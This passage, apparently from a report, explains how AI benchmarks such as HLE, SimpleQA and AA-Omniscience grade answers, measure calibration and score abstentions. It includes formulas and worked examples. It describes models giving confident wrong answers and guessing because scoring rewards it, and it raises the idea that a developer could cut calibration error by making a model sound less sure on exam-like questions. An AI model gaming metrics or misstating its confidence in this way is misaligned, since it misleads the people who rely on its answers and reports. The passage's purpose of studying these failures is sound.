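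Phan and colleagues print an example of the grader's output in which the reference answer is cos(π/*n*) / (2(1 + cos(π/*n*))) and the reply is cot(π/*n*) / (2 cot(π/2*n*)). These expressions are equal, but a program that compared the text character by character would mark the reply wrong. The grader must recognise such equivalents and allow a small margin for numerical answers. It must not try to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This makes marking more consistent, but it also means that a correct reply is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

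A grader can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. If it rejects a share *r* of correct answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy *a* will score

*a* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

With *r* at zero and *f* at 2%, a model that is truly right 5% of the time scores 6.9%, over a third too high. For a model that is right 80% of the time, wrongly rejecting 2% of correct answers matters more than wrongly accepting 2% of incorrect ones, and lowers the score by 1.6 points. A stricter or more lenient grader can therefore reorder models whose scores are close. On the leaderboard page, Phan and colleagues expect graders to differ slightly in borderline cases, such as how much precision to require, and ask researchers to publish the grader and prompt they used. They do not report measuring these differences.

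The grader also affects confidence scores directly. HLE's grader has instructions to record 100% confidence when a reply states none, so a wrong answer with no stated confidence counts as the most extreme kind of confident error.

Marking mistakes can also affect which questions enter the exam. HLE's instructions warned reviewers that the automatic comparison sometimes marked correct replies wrong, and asked them to check that the models had failed. If a reviewer missed such a mistake, a question the models had answered correctly could enter the exam.

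### How re-marking changed a count of confident errors

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, shows how much marking can matter. Sánchez tested six leading models on 41 questions about a synthetic archive of finance and insurance documents. The models worked as agents, with tools to search and read the files. Each model attempted each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole archive. The models had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and abstaining was not a scored option.

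With the whole archive available, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, and 120 of these (72%) had a confidence of about 80% or more. Sánchez left out another 14 wrong answers that had no confidence. Recording their confidence as 100%, as HLE does, would have raised the share to 74%.

The original grader was a program that looked for the expected words or numbers in a reply. It could reject "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million", or a company's stock ticker when the key had its legal name. When the answers were provisionally regraded by meaning, fewer were wrong, and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence fell to about half.

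If the second marking only removed answers from those marked wrong, the drop from 72% to about half means it removed roughly 70 or more of the 167, most of them stated with high confidence. This is expected because models tend to be more confident when they are right, so correct answers that a grader rejects tend to be counted as confident errors. Still, many confident errors remained under every scoring method that Sánchez tried.

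Marking mistakes also created a false difference between companies. One answer key required a detail that the question had not asked for. The grader marked 12 of the models' 36 answers to that question as correct. All 12 came from three companies' models, which happened to include the detail, while the other three companies' models scored zero.

Sánchez reviewed 84 answers without seeing which model had written them or how the program had marked them. This was a useful check, but Sánchez was also the paper's only author, and the automated second marking was sometimes too lenient. The 41 questions about financial documents show that a count of confident errors can depend heavily on the grader, but they can't show how often models make such errors on HLE.

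### Checking an apparent confident error

Checking every marked error can take hundreds of hours of specialist time. A random sample of 100 is often enough to show whether the key is a serious problem. If 44 of the 100 turn out to be the key's mistakes, the true share is probably between about 34% and 54%. For each error in the sample:

1. Read the full reply. Confirm that the model really stated the recorded confidence and that the grader extracted its final answer, not an intermediate result.
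2. Compare the answer with the key by hand. Allow for different units, rounding, date formats and names, and check that the key does not require anything the question left out.
3. Read the question for missing conditions or damaged formulas. For an HLE question, look up its status in *HLE-Verified*, but treat a revision or an "uncertain" label as a reason to look further, not as a verdict.
4. Ask a specialist to solve the question without seeing the key or the model's reply. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, check that question early, but remember that models can share a mistake.
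5. If the specialist's answer differs from the key, examine the contributor's worked solution and the literature, and bring in a second specialist. Let the contributor respond, but leave the decision to someone else.
6. Classify the case as a model error, a key or grader error, or unresolved. Calculate the rate of confident errors twice, first counting every unresolved case as a model error and then counting none of them, and publish both figures.
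7. Check a random sample of answers marked right in the same way. Anyone who rechecks only the marked errors can raise a model's score but never lower it.

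## Asking for confidence and measuring calibration

After those checks, the next step is to find out how sure the model was of the wrong answers that remain. In HLE, Phan and colleagues ask the model directly. They send every question with the same instruction to reply in three labelled parts: an explanation, an answer, and a confidence score between 0% and 100% for that answer. They took this set-up from SimpleQA.

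### From a reply to a pair of numbers

One question in the exam by Phan and colleagues is about set theory without the axiom of choice. AC(*n*) is the claim that, for any family of sets with *n* elements each, one can choose an element from every set at once. The model has to give the largest *n* for which AC(2) implies AC(*n*). A good reply would sketch an argument, put 4 on the answer line and end with something like "Confidence: 85%".

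That 85% applies only to the answer, 4, so it looks well judged even if the argument is bad. The model also states its confidence after arguing for its answer, so it is assessing a finished reply rather than forecasting whether it can solve the problem.

After the grader extracts the confidence and marks the answer, each question has a pair of numbers, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a score of 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. Every measure in this section is calculated from these pairs.

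Benchmarks differ in how they handle replies that state no confidence. HLE records their confidence as 100%. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on four-option questions and assigned each refusal or unreadable reply a random answer at 25% confidence. They kept these replies because dropping them would favor models that refuse the hardest questions.

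The wording of the request can also affect calibration, so a calibration result applies to a model and a prompt together. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, gave four OpenAI models GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that such models almost always solve. o3 got 96.7% right but stated only 84% confidence on average. The researchers then asked the models to explain their confidence scores. o3 never supplied the explanations, yet it stopped giving scores below 50%, and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9% with no real change in accuracy. The other three models' calibration errors did not change.

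Instead of asking a model for its confidence, researchers can sometimes read the probabilities it computes internally for each option. But companies often hide these probabilities. The probabilities also suit HLE poorly, because after a page of derivation the last line may be almost certain given what precedes it, even if the derivation is wrong. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, but according to Han and colleagues this takes about 100 times as much computation.

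### Five hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% | 55 points |
| 70% | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% | 40 points |
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 10 points |
| All answers | 500 | 160 | 340 | 32% | 40 points |

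The mean confidence is 72%, and the accuracy is 32%. The 40-point gap is the simplest summary of overconfidence, and its sign shows the direction of the error, since an underconfident model would have a negative gap. However, opposite mistakes cancel. If a model states 100% confidence on half its answers and 0% on the other half, and is right half the time in each group, its gap is zero even though its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

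HLE's measure avoids this by comparing confidence with accuracy group by group. The *RMS calibration error* (RMS stands for root mean square) is

√[ Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × (*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² ].

*N* is the total number of answers, and *n*ᵢ is the number in group *i*. *a*ᵢ is the share of that group's answers that are right, and *c*ᵢ is the group's mean stated confidence. The sign Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Squaring makes every gap count as positive, and the square root at the end turns the total back into percentage points. For the 500 answers:

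- The 95% group contributes 0.4 × 0.55² = 0.121.
- The 70% group contributes 0.4 × 0.40² = 0.064.
- The 30% group contributes 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.002.

The total is 0.187, and its square root, the RMS calibration error, is 43%. The 95% group contains two-fifths of the answers but accounts for almost two-thirds of the total, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight.

Many papers report *expected calibration error* (ECE) instead. It uses the size of each gap without squaring:

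Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|.

This gives 0.22 + 0.16 + 0.02, or 40%. That equals mean confidence minus accuracy only because the model is overconfident in every group.

The RMS version is never lower than ECE, and it is higher when the gaps between confidence and accuracy are uneven. A model that is off by 40 points everywhere scores 40% on both. A model that is off by 80 points on half its answers and perfectly calibrated on the rest has an ECE of 40% and an RMS error of 57%. Reported calibration errors are therefore hard to compare unless the formula is given. Neither formula shows the direction of the error, so o3's 24% on GSM8K, which came from underconfidence, looks the same as 24% from overconfidence.

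### A group that the code leaves out

Groups are necessary because a test rarely has enough answers at exactly 83% confidence to estimate the accuracy at that level. HLE uses the default settings of the method from *PixMix* (2021), a paper on image classifiers by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. This adaptive method sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of similar size. *AugMix* (2019), an earlier paper on image classifiers, specifies 100 predictions per group.

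The usual alternative is to divide the confidence scale into ten or fifteen bands of equal width. Some bands may be nearly empty, so the accuracy measured in them is mostly luck. Round numbers are also a problem, because deciding whether exactly 70% belongs with the sixties or the seventies can move hundreds of answers at once. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report ECE with ten bands and warn that the result depends on that choice.

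Hendrycks's calculation is available in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, part of an open library for testing how models handle unusual inputs. The library's version, which credits a repository of Hendrycks's as its source, does the following:

1. Sort the answers from least to most confident.
2. Cut them into groups of 100 and add any remainder to the last group, which can therefore hold up to 199.
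3. Square each group's gap and weight it by the group's share of all answers.
4. Add up the results and take the square root.

The loop that carries out step 3 stops one group early, so it leaves out the most confident answers, the group that matters most for studying confident errors. Because the weights still use the full total, the calculation treats that group as perfectly calibrated.

In the worked example, the code would form five groups and drop one of the two groups at 95% confidence. If the right answers at that level are split evenly between those two groups, the total falls from 0.187 to 0.127 and the calibration error falls from 43% to 36%.

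The code drops a smaller share of the answers on a large test. With 2,500 answers it drops 4%, and if those were overconfident by 50 points, including them would raise a reported calibration error of 40% to only about 41%. With 100 to 199 answers, the code makes a single group and the loop skips it, so every model gets a calibration error of 0%. With 99 or fewer, the code crashes. HLE has about 100 engineering questions, so running the code on them alone would produce one of these two results.

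HLE's own scores probably have the same gap. Han and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, replaced each model's confidence scores with random numbers from 0 to 100 and recalculated the RMS error on HLE. If every answer counts, the result should be close to

√[ 1/12 + (0.5 − *a*)² ],

where *a* is the model's accuracy and 1/12 is the variance of a random number between 0 and 1. That comes to 41% for o3 and 51% for o1. Han and colleagues report 36% and 45%. Dropping the most confident 100 to 199 answers would give 35% to 38% for o3 and 44% to 48% for o1, which fits. Their baselines for o4-mini and o3-mini are also four or five points too low. This is indirect evidence, but four shortfalls in the same direction are hard to put down to chance.

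Grouping the answers also causes two smaller problems. First, even a perfectly calibrated model would not score exactly 0%. In a group of 100 answers that each have a 30% chance of being right, the share that are right typically differs from 30% by four or five points. Second, errors within a group can still cancel. If a model states 90% confidence for half the group and 50% for the other half, and 70% of each half are right, the group looks perfectly calibrated. Both problems matter most when models are close to calibrated, which they have not been on HLE.

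### The Brier score

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each confidence and what happened:

(1 / *N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)².

Here *p* is the stated confidence for one answer, and *y* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The answers at 95% add 108.5, those at 70% add 74 and those at 30% add 17, for a total of 199.5. Dividing that by the 500 answers gives a Brier score of 0.40, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

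Its main attraction is that it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating what it really takes the probability to be. Suppose an answer has a true chance *t* of being right and the model states *p*. The expected score is

*t* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*) × *p*² = *t* × (1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)².

Once the model has chosen its answer, *t* × (1 − *t*) is fixed. The model can only reduce (*p* − *t*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *t*. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.54 for stating 95% and 0.24 for stating 40%. Stating less than 40% would also raise the average penalty.

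*AugMix* notes that the Brier score equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus a quantity called refinement, which is the average of *a*ᵢ × (1 − *a*ᵢ) over the groups. For the 500 answers, refinement is 0.212 and the squared calibration error is 0.187, which add up to 0.399, the Brier score before rounding. If the model had stated each group's true accuracy (40%, 30% and 20%) as its confidence, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.212. Only better answers, or confidence scores that separate right from wrong more sharply, could lower it further.

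Because of refinement, the Brier score depends heavily on how hard the test is. A model that is right 3% of the time and always states 3% scores about 0.03, while one that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the less accurate one gets the better (lower) score. A useful baseline is stating 50% for every answer, which scores 0.25 on any test. The model in the earlier example would have scored better by doing this.

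On *Confidence Bench*, guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also stress that their most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because that model and the best-calibrated one both have a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimal places.

### Whether confidence separates right from wrong

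A reader deciding which answers to check cares less about whether 95% confidence means 95% accuracy than about whether wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. Researchers call the second property *discrimination* and usually measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

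Pairing each of the 160 right answers in the example with each of the 340 wrong ones gives 54,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 22,400 of them, and 19,600 are ties. Counting each tie as half brings the total to 32,200, and dividing that by the number of pairs gives an AUROC of 0.59. The model's confidence therefore carries only a little information about which answers are wrong.

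AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a badly calibrated model can still discriminate well. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on medical examination questions and case descriptions. The probabilities that one of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, gave to its selected answers had an ECE of 33% and an AUROC of 0.81.

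*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found the same pattern on much harder problems. The model estimated its probability of solving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its estimates implied about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, again worse than stating 50% for every problem. Its AUROC was 0.71, though this is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. The model solved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, and two of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%. The ranking could therefore help a mathematician with limited time decide where to start, even though the percentages were far too high.

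### Counting the confident errors

None of these averages gives the number of confident errors, so it is worth simply counting them. At a threshold of 95%, the example has 120, and what that figure means depends on the denominator:

- 120 of the 340 wrong answers, or 35%, came with 95% confidence.
- 120 of the 200 answers at 95% confidence, or 60%, were wrong.
- 120 of all 500 answers, or 24%, were confident errors.

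Someone deciding whether to rely on a 95% answer needs the 60%. A headline could use any of the three.

The threshold matters just as much. Lowering it to 70% raises the count of confident errors from 120 to 260, or 76% of all errors. The count should also be compared with that of a calibrated model, which would still get about ten of 200 answers wrong at 95% confidence. Around 110 of the 120 errors are therefore a sign of overconfidence.

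### One set of answers, four sets of confidence scores

The measures can disagree badly. The 500 answers, 160 of them right, are the same throughout the table, and only the confidence scores differ. The calibration error is calculated by grouping answers with the same stated confidence. The last column is the number of errors a reader would find by checking the 100 answers with the lowest confidence, choosing at random among ties.

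| Confidence stated | RMS calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Errors at 95% or more | Errors found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 70% and 30%, as above | 43% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 120 | 80 |
| 40%, 30% and 20% for the same groups | 0% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0 | 80 |
| 32% for every answer | 0% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0 | About 68 |
| 60% if right, 50% if wrong | 47% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |

A model that gets 32% of its answers right and states 32% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, so a reader can't use it to decide which answers to check. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *ProbabilityBench* that a predictor can be calibrated by always reporting the overall rate. They tested models on simulated cases with known probabilities, which let them compare each stated probability with the true one.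 That comparison isn't possible on HLE, where each question yields only one right or wrong answer.

The model with 60% and 50% has the worst calibration error in the table, yet a reader who noticed the pattern could use it to find every mistake. No real model behaves like this, but the example shows that calibration error depends little on how well a model's confidence separates its wrong answers from its right ones.

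Real models can move their stated confidence part of the way towards the constant 32%. Han and colleagues point out that most models score low on HLE, so stating lower confidence is enough to reduce their calibration error. o3's calibration error on HLE was 34%, far below its predecessors' but only slightly below the 36% that random confidence scores gave. A developer could get a similar improvement by training a model to sound less sure about anything that looks like an exam question.

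### Does a high calibration error indicate hallucination?

*Hallucination* is the common name for a language model's plausible but false statements. Phan and colleagues describe models' high calibration errors on HLE as "indicative of hallucination". On the exam's leaderboard page, they call calibration errors above 80%, together with accuracy below 10%, strong evidence of hallucination in every model they tested at launch.

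Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accept that the two may be loosely related but object to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. They give two counterexamples:

- A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0%, although every answer is false.
- A model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%, although it never says anything false.

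The Brier score fails in the same way. It gives a perfect 0 to the model that is always wrong and the worst possible score, 1, to the model that is always right. AUROC is undefined for both models, because it compares right answers with wrong ones and each model has only one kind.

The always-wrong model is a stronger counterexample to HLE's claim under some definitions of hallucination than others. Kalai and colleagues open their paper by describing hallucinations as overconfident falsehoods, which would hardly include an answer given at 0% confidence. Their formal analysis, however, covers any plausible falsehood. They also have a practical reason for the broader definition. Some users ignore warnings of low confidence, so in many settings a model would do better to withhold the answer. The always-right model is a problem for HLE's claim under either definition, since it has the highest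 possible calibration error and no falsehoods.

Still, HLE's claim was about high calibration error combined with low accuracy, which rules out the always-right model. It also rules out underconfidence as the main cause of the error. A group's confidence can fall below its accuracy by no more than the accuracy itself, so underconfident groups can add at most the overall accuracy to the squared calibration error. With accuracy below 10% and calibration error above 80%, underconfidence contributes at most 0.10 out of at least 0.64. The rest must come from overconfidence, and with so few right answers, most of the overconfident answers must be wrong. The inference was therefore sound for the models of early 2025, at least if a hallucination is a wrong answer with high stated confidence.

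A high calibration error becomes weaker evidence of overconfidence as models become more accurate. At 50% accuracy, a calibration error of 40% could come from a model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer or from one that assigns 10% to every answer. Publishing the mean confidence next to the calibration error would distinguish the two cases and require no extra work.

### Why report it anyway

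Measuring calibration error takes one extra line in the prompt and no access to a model's internal workings, so researchers can do it for any company's model. Unlike accuracy, calibration error also reflects how confident a model is when it is wrong. Two models that each get 340 of 500 questions wrong have the same accuracy, even if one states 95% confidence in its wrong answers and the other states 5%.

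AUROC can't replace a calibration measurement, because a reader can't tell from a ranking where to stop trusting the answers. Suppose looking up an answer costs $1 and acting on a wrong one costs $10. If 95% confidence means a 5% chance of error, acting on the answer unchecked has an expected cost of 0.05 × $10 = $0.50, so the reader should not look it up. But in the example, 60% of the answers given at 95% confidence are wrong, so the expected cost is actually $6 and the reader should look up every one. The reader can discover this only by comparing stated confidence with accuracy.

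The HLE leaderboard ranks models by accuracy but lists calibration errors beside most of the scores, and its makers ask readers to treat them as important. The calibration errors would be more useful alongside the mean confidence, an AUROC and a count of confident errors at a stated threshold, all of which can be computed from the same pairs of confidence and correctness. Publishing the pairs themselves would be best, because anyone could then choose different groups or include the one that the code leaves out.

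## Scoring wrong answers and abstentions on short-fact tests

Short-fact tests let a model decline to answer instead of stating a low confidence. Their makers therefore have to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer compared with no answer, and that decision can reverse the ranking of two models.

### SimpleQA's three grades

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, in late 2024. Wei and colleagues had annotators write each question, link to a web page that supported the answer, and read four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. They could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. Answers also had to stay true over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season.

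This filter was milder than HLE's, which accepted an exact-answer question only if every model failed it, so it should have let through a smaller proportion of wrong keys. In the researchers' check of 1,000 finished questions, 56 answers disagreed with the key. The researchers reviewed these answers and attributed half of the disagreements to mistakes by the grader or the annotator. The other 28 came from real faults in the questions, such as ambiguity or reputable sources that contradict each other, so the researchers estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

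The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and advice to look it up online counts as not attempted. A right answer gets full credit even if it is hedged, but a reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too is marked incorrect, because a false statement counts even when hedged.

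The table compares three of the paper's eight models to show how differently they used the option to decline. The figures are percentages, and the last column is right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
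| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |

The *F-score* combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* abstentions, it equals

2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite giving far more wrong answers. Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score always rewards a guess with at least an even chance of being right, but the threshold is usually much lower. Replacing an abstention with an answer adds 1 to the score's denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. For GPT-4o that threshold is about 19%, so it could get four out of five extra guesses wrong and still raise its score slightly.

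The same paper suggests a score that avoids this loophole by deducting a fixed number of points for each wrong answer. With a deduction of 9 points, a model needs to get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero. The best of the eight models, o1-preview, got 47% of its attempts right.

### SimpleQA Verified

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. Many of the original questions were near-duplicates. For example, 119 asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The team kept only one question per source page, removed similar questions and balanced the topics and types of answer. They also removed 809 questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their content.

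The Google team dropped only 145 questions for conflicting sources or unclear answers. That was 12% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a question with conflicting sources may still have a correct answer key. Whenever the team chose which questions to keep, it had also favoured those that three leading models got wrong, which raises the share of questions with wrong keys, as it did in HLE.

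Cleaning made the test easier. The F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. The team then removed 73 questions that all three models could answer, which lowered the score to 55.6%, almost the same as on the original 4,326 questions.

Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the grader by having it mark each reply ten times and then reading the replies whose marks varied most. One question asks how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The answer key gives 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. The team now gives the grader a range of acceptable values for numerical questions. Other replies were hard to classify as either an answer or a refusal. When asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show gives no exact number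 but that he had been there a very long time.

If a model sees only the question, neither version of the test is a controlled measure of its willingness to answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, which covers the research group's own runs of the test, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Low accuracy could therefore mean that a model lacked knowledge or was cautious. On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction not to abstain and retired its earlier scores. The new scores measure recall more cleanly, but they no longer show whether a model recognises what it doesn't know.

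### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, by contrast, encourages models to abstain. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields because they matter economically and depend on precise facts.

An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, using recent editions where possible. It then revises or discards them:

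- A question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had many possible answers. The system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.
- A question about the error thrown in "the example of super.prop" made sense only to someone with the source open. The revision asks which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop.
- A question about the date on which someone last modified the Python 3.13 documentation tested a detail of the source and no useful knowledge, so the system removed it.

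The team also tried the questions on models from many companies to check that they were hard enough. Automation makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions, and people only review and validate the results. The main risk is that questions phrased by GPT-5 might favor GPT-5 and related models. These models had no obvious advantage at launch, when GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got about 39% of the questions right and 49% wrong. Unlike Wei and colleagues, Jackson and colleagues do not estimate how many of their reference answers are wrong.

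Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt names the topic, asks for the answer alone, and instructs the model to say so if it does not know or needs more information, because that is better than a wrong answer. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gives one of four marks. For the heating value of coke, where the key has 24.8, they work as follows:

| Grade | Example | What it means |
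|---|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" | Matches the key |
| Partially correct | "25" | Accurate, but at the wrong level of detail |
| Incorrect | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Contradicts the key |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Gives no answer |

AA-Omniscience grades hedged answers differently from SimpleQA. One of its questions asks who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and the answer key gives the philosopher Carl Ginet. In an example from the grader's instructions, a model replies that it doesn't know but the answer could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and the reply is classified as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's rules, this reply would probably be marked incorrect because it includes a wrong name alongside the right one. Abstention rates on the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

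### Three scores from the same replies

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of correct answers, partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Jackson and colleagues calculate three main scores:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *n*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *n*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *n*)

The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not fully correct. The *net score*, the paper's Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero.

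Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partial answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 40 |
| Wrong | 45 | 15 |
| Abstained | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 45% | 40% |
| Net score | 0 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 45/55 = 82% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Share of attempts that are right | 50% | 73% |

A scores five points higher on accuracy, but B does much better on the other measures. A attempts 35 more questions than B, which gives it five more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. If A is the same as B except that it guesses more readily, one in seven of its extra guesses was right. Someone who can easily check each suggestion, such as a person trying to remember a film title, might still prefer A, but the engineer with the furnace would want B.

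### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models like A keep appearing because most tests reward them. Without a deduction for wrong answers, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Jackson and colleagues wanted to remove this incentive by deducting points.

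Guessing starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be inferred from a pattern, so if the model has never seen the date, any specific answer it gives is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that, under simplified conditions, a model trained only to predict text will give false answers about such facts at a rate at least close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but that would lower its score on a test scored by accuracy. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

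Their clearest example is a real pair of models, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which resemble A and B. They gave both models SimpleQA, first without mentioning scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess. The first three columns are percentages of all questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
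| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini got more answers right than GPT-5-mini only because it guessed. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini got more right. GPT-5-mini also chose well which questions to skip. When it guessed on nearly all of them, its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56, which suggests that it would have got only about 9% of the skipped questions right. It was right on 43% of the questions it had chosen to answer.

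### Announcing the price of an error

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues set out in their 2025 preprint is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, announce it with each question, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. The expected score for an answer with probability *q* of being right is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

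The model should answer only if its expected score, *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *q* × (1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*) × *t*, which simplifies to *q* > *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the deduction for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint lists it as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later *Nature* paper.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2, so the model should abstain.

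If the two models' replies stay the same, their totals are:

| Threshold *t* | Deduction per error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −90 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −360 | −95 |

The net score is the case where *t* is 0.5. Model B moves ahead once the deduction for an error exceeds a sixth of a point. At *t* = 0.75, where each error loses three points, both models would do better by answering nothing, because fewer than 75% of their attempts are right (73% for B). But a model that was told the deduction could withhold the answers it was least confident in. If B dropped ten of its wrong answers and five of its right ones, it would score 35 − 5 × 3 = 20.

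The right threshold for answering depends on how the answer will be used. In the earlier calculation, *s* was the harm from having to look up an answer and *H* the harm from acting on a wrong one. For a reader who never catches an error, answering is better than abstaining only if *q* is above 1 − *s*/*H*. The net score's threshold of 0.5 suits this reader if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a gap. If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm, the threshold should be 0.99. At that same ratio, the threshold falls to about 0.83 for a reader who catches 95% of errors before acting.

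Some exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and, formerly, the American SAT. Candidates in such exams know the rules in advance, whereas hallucination tests have mostly applied the deduction without announcing it. AA-Omniscience discloses part of the rule, since its prompt says that abstaining is better than being wrong but not by how much. Without that information, a cautious model might withhold an answer to which it assigns a 60% chance of being right, and so lose an expected 0.2 points. Announcing the confidence threshold for answering makes the test fairer to cautious models, and also tests whether a model can adjust to different penalties.

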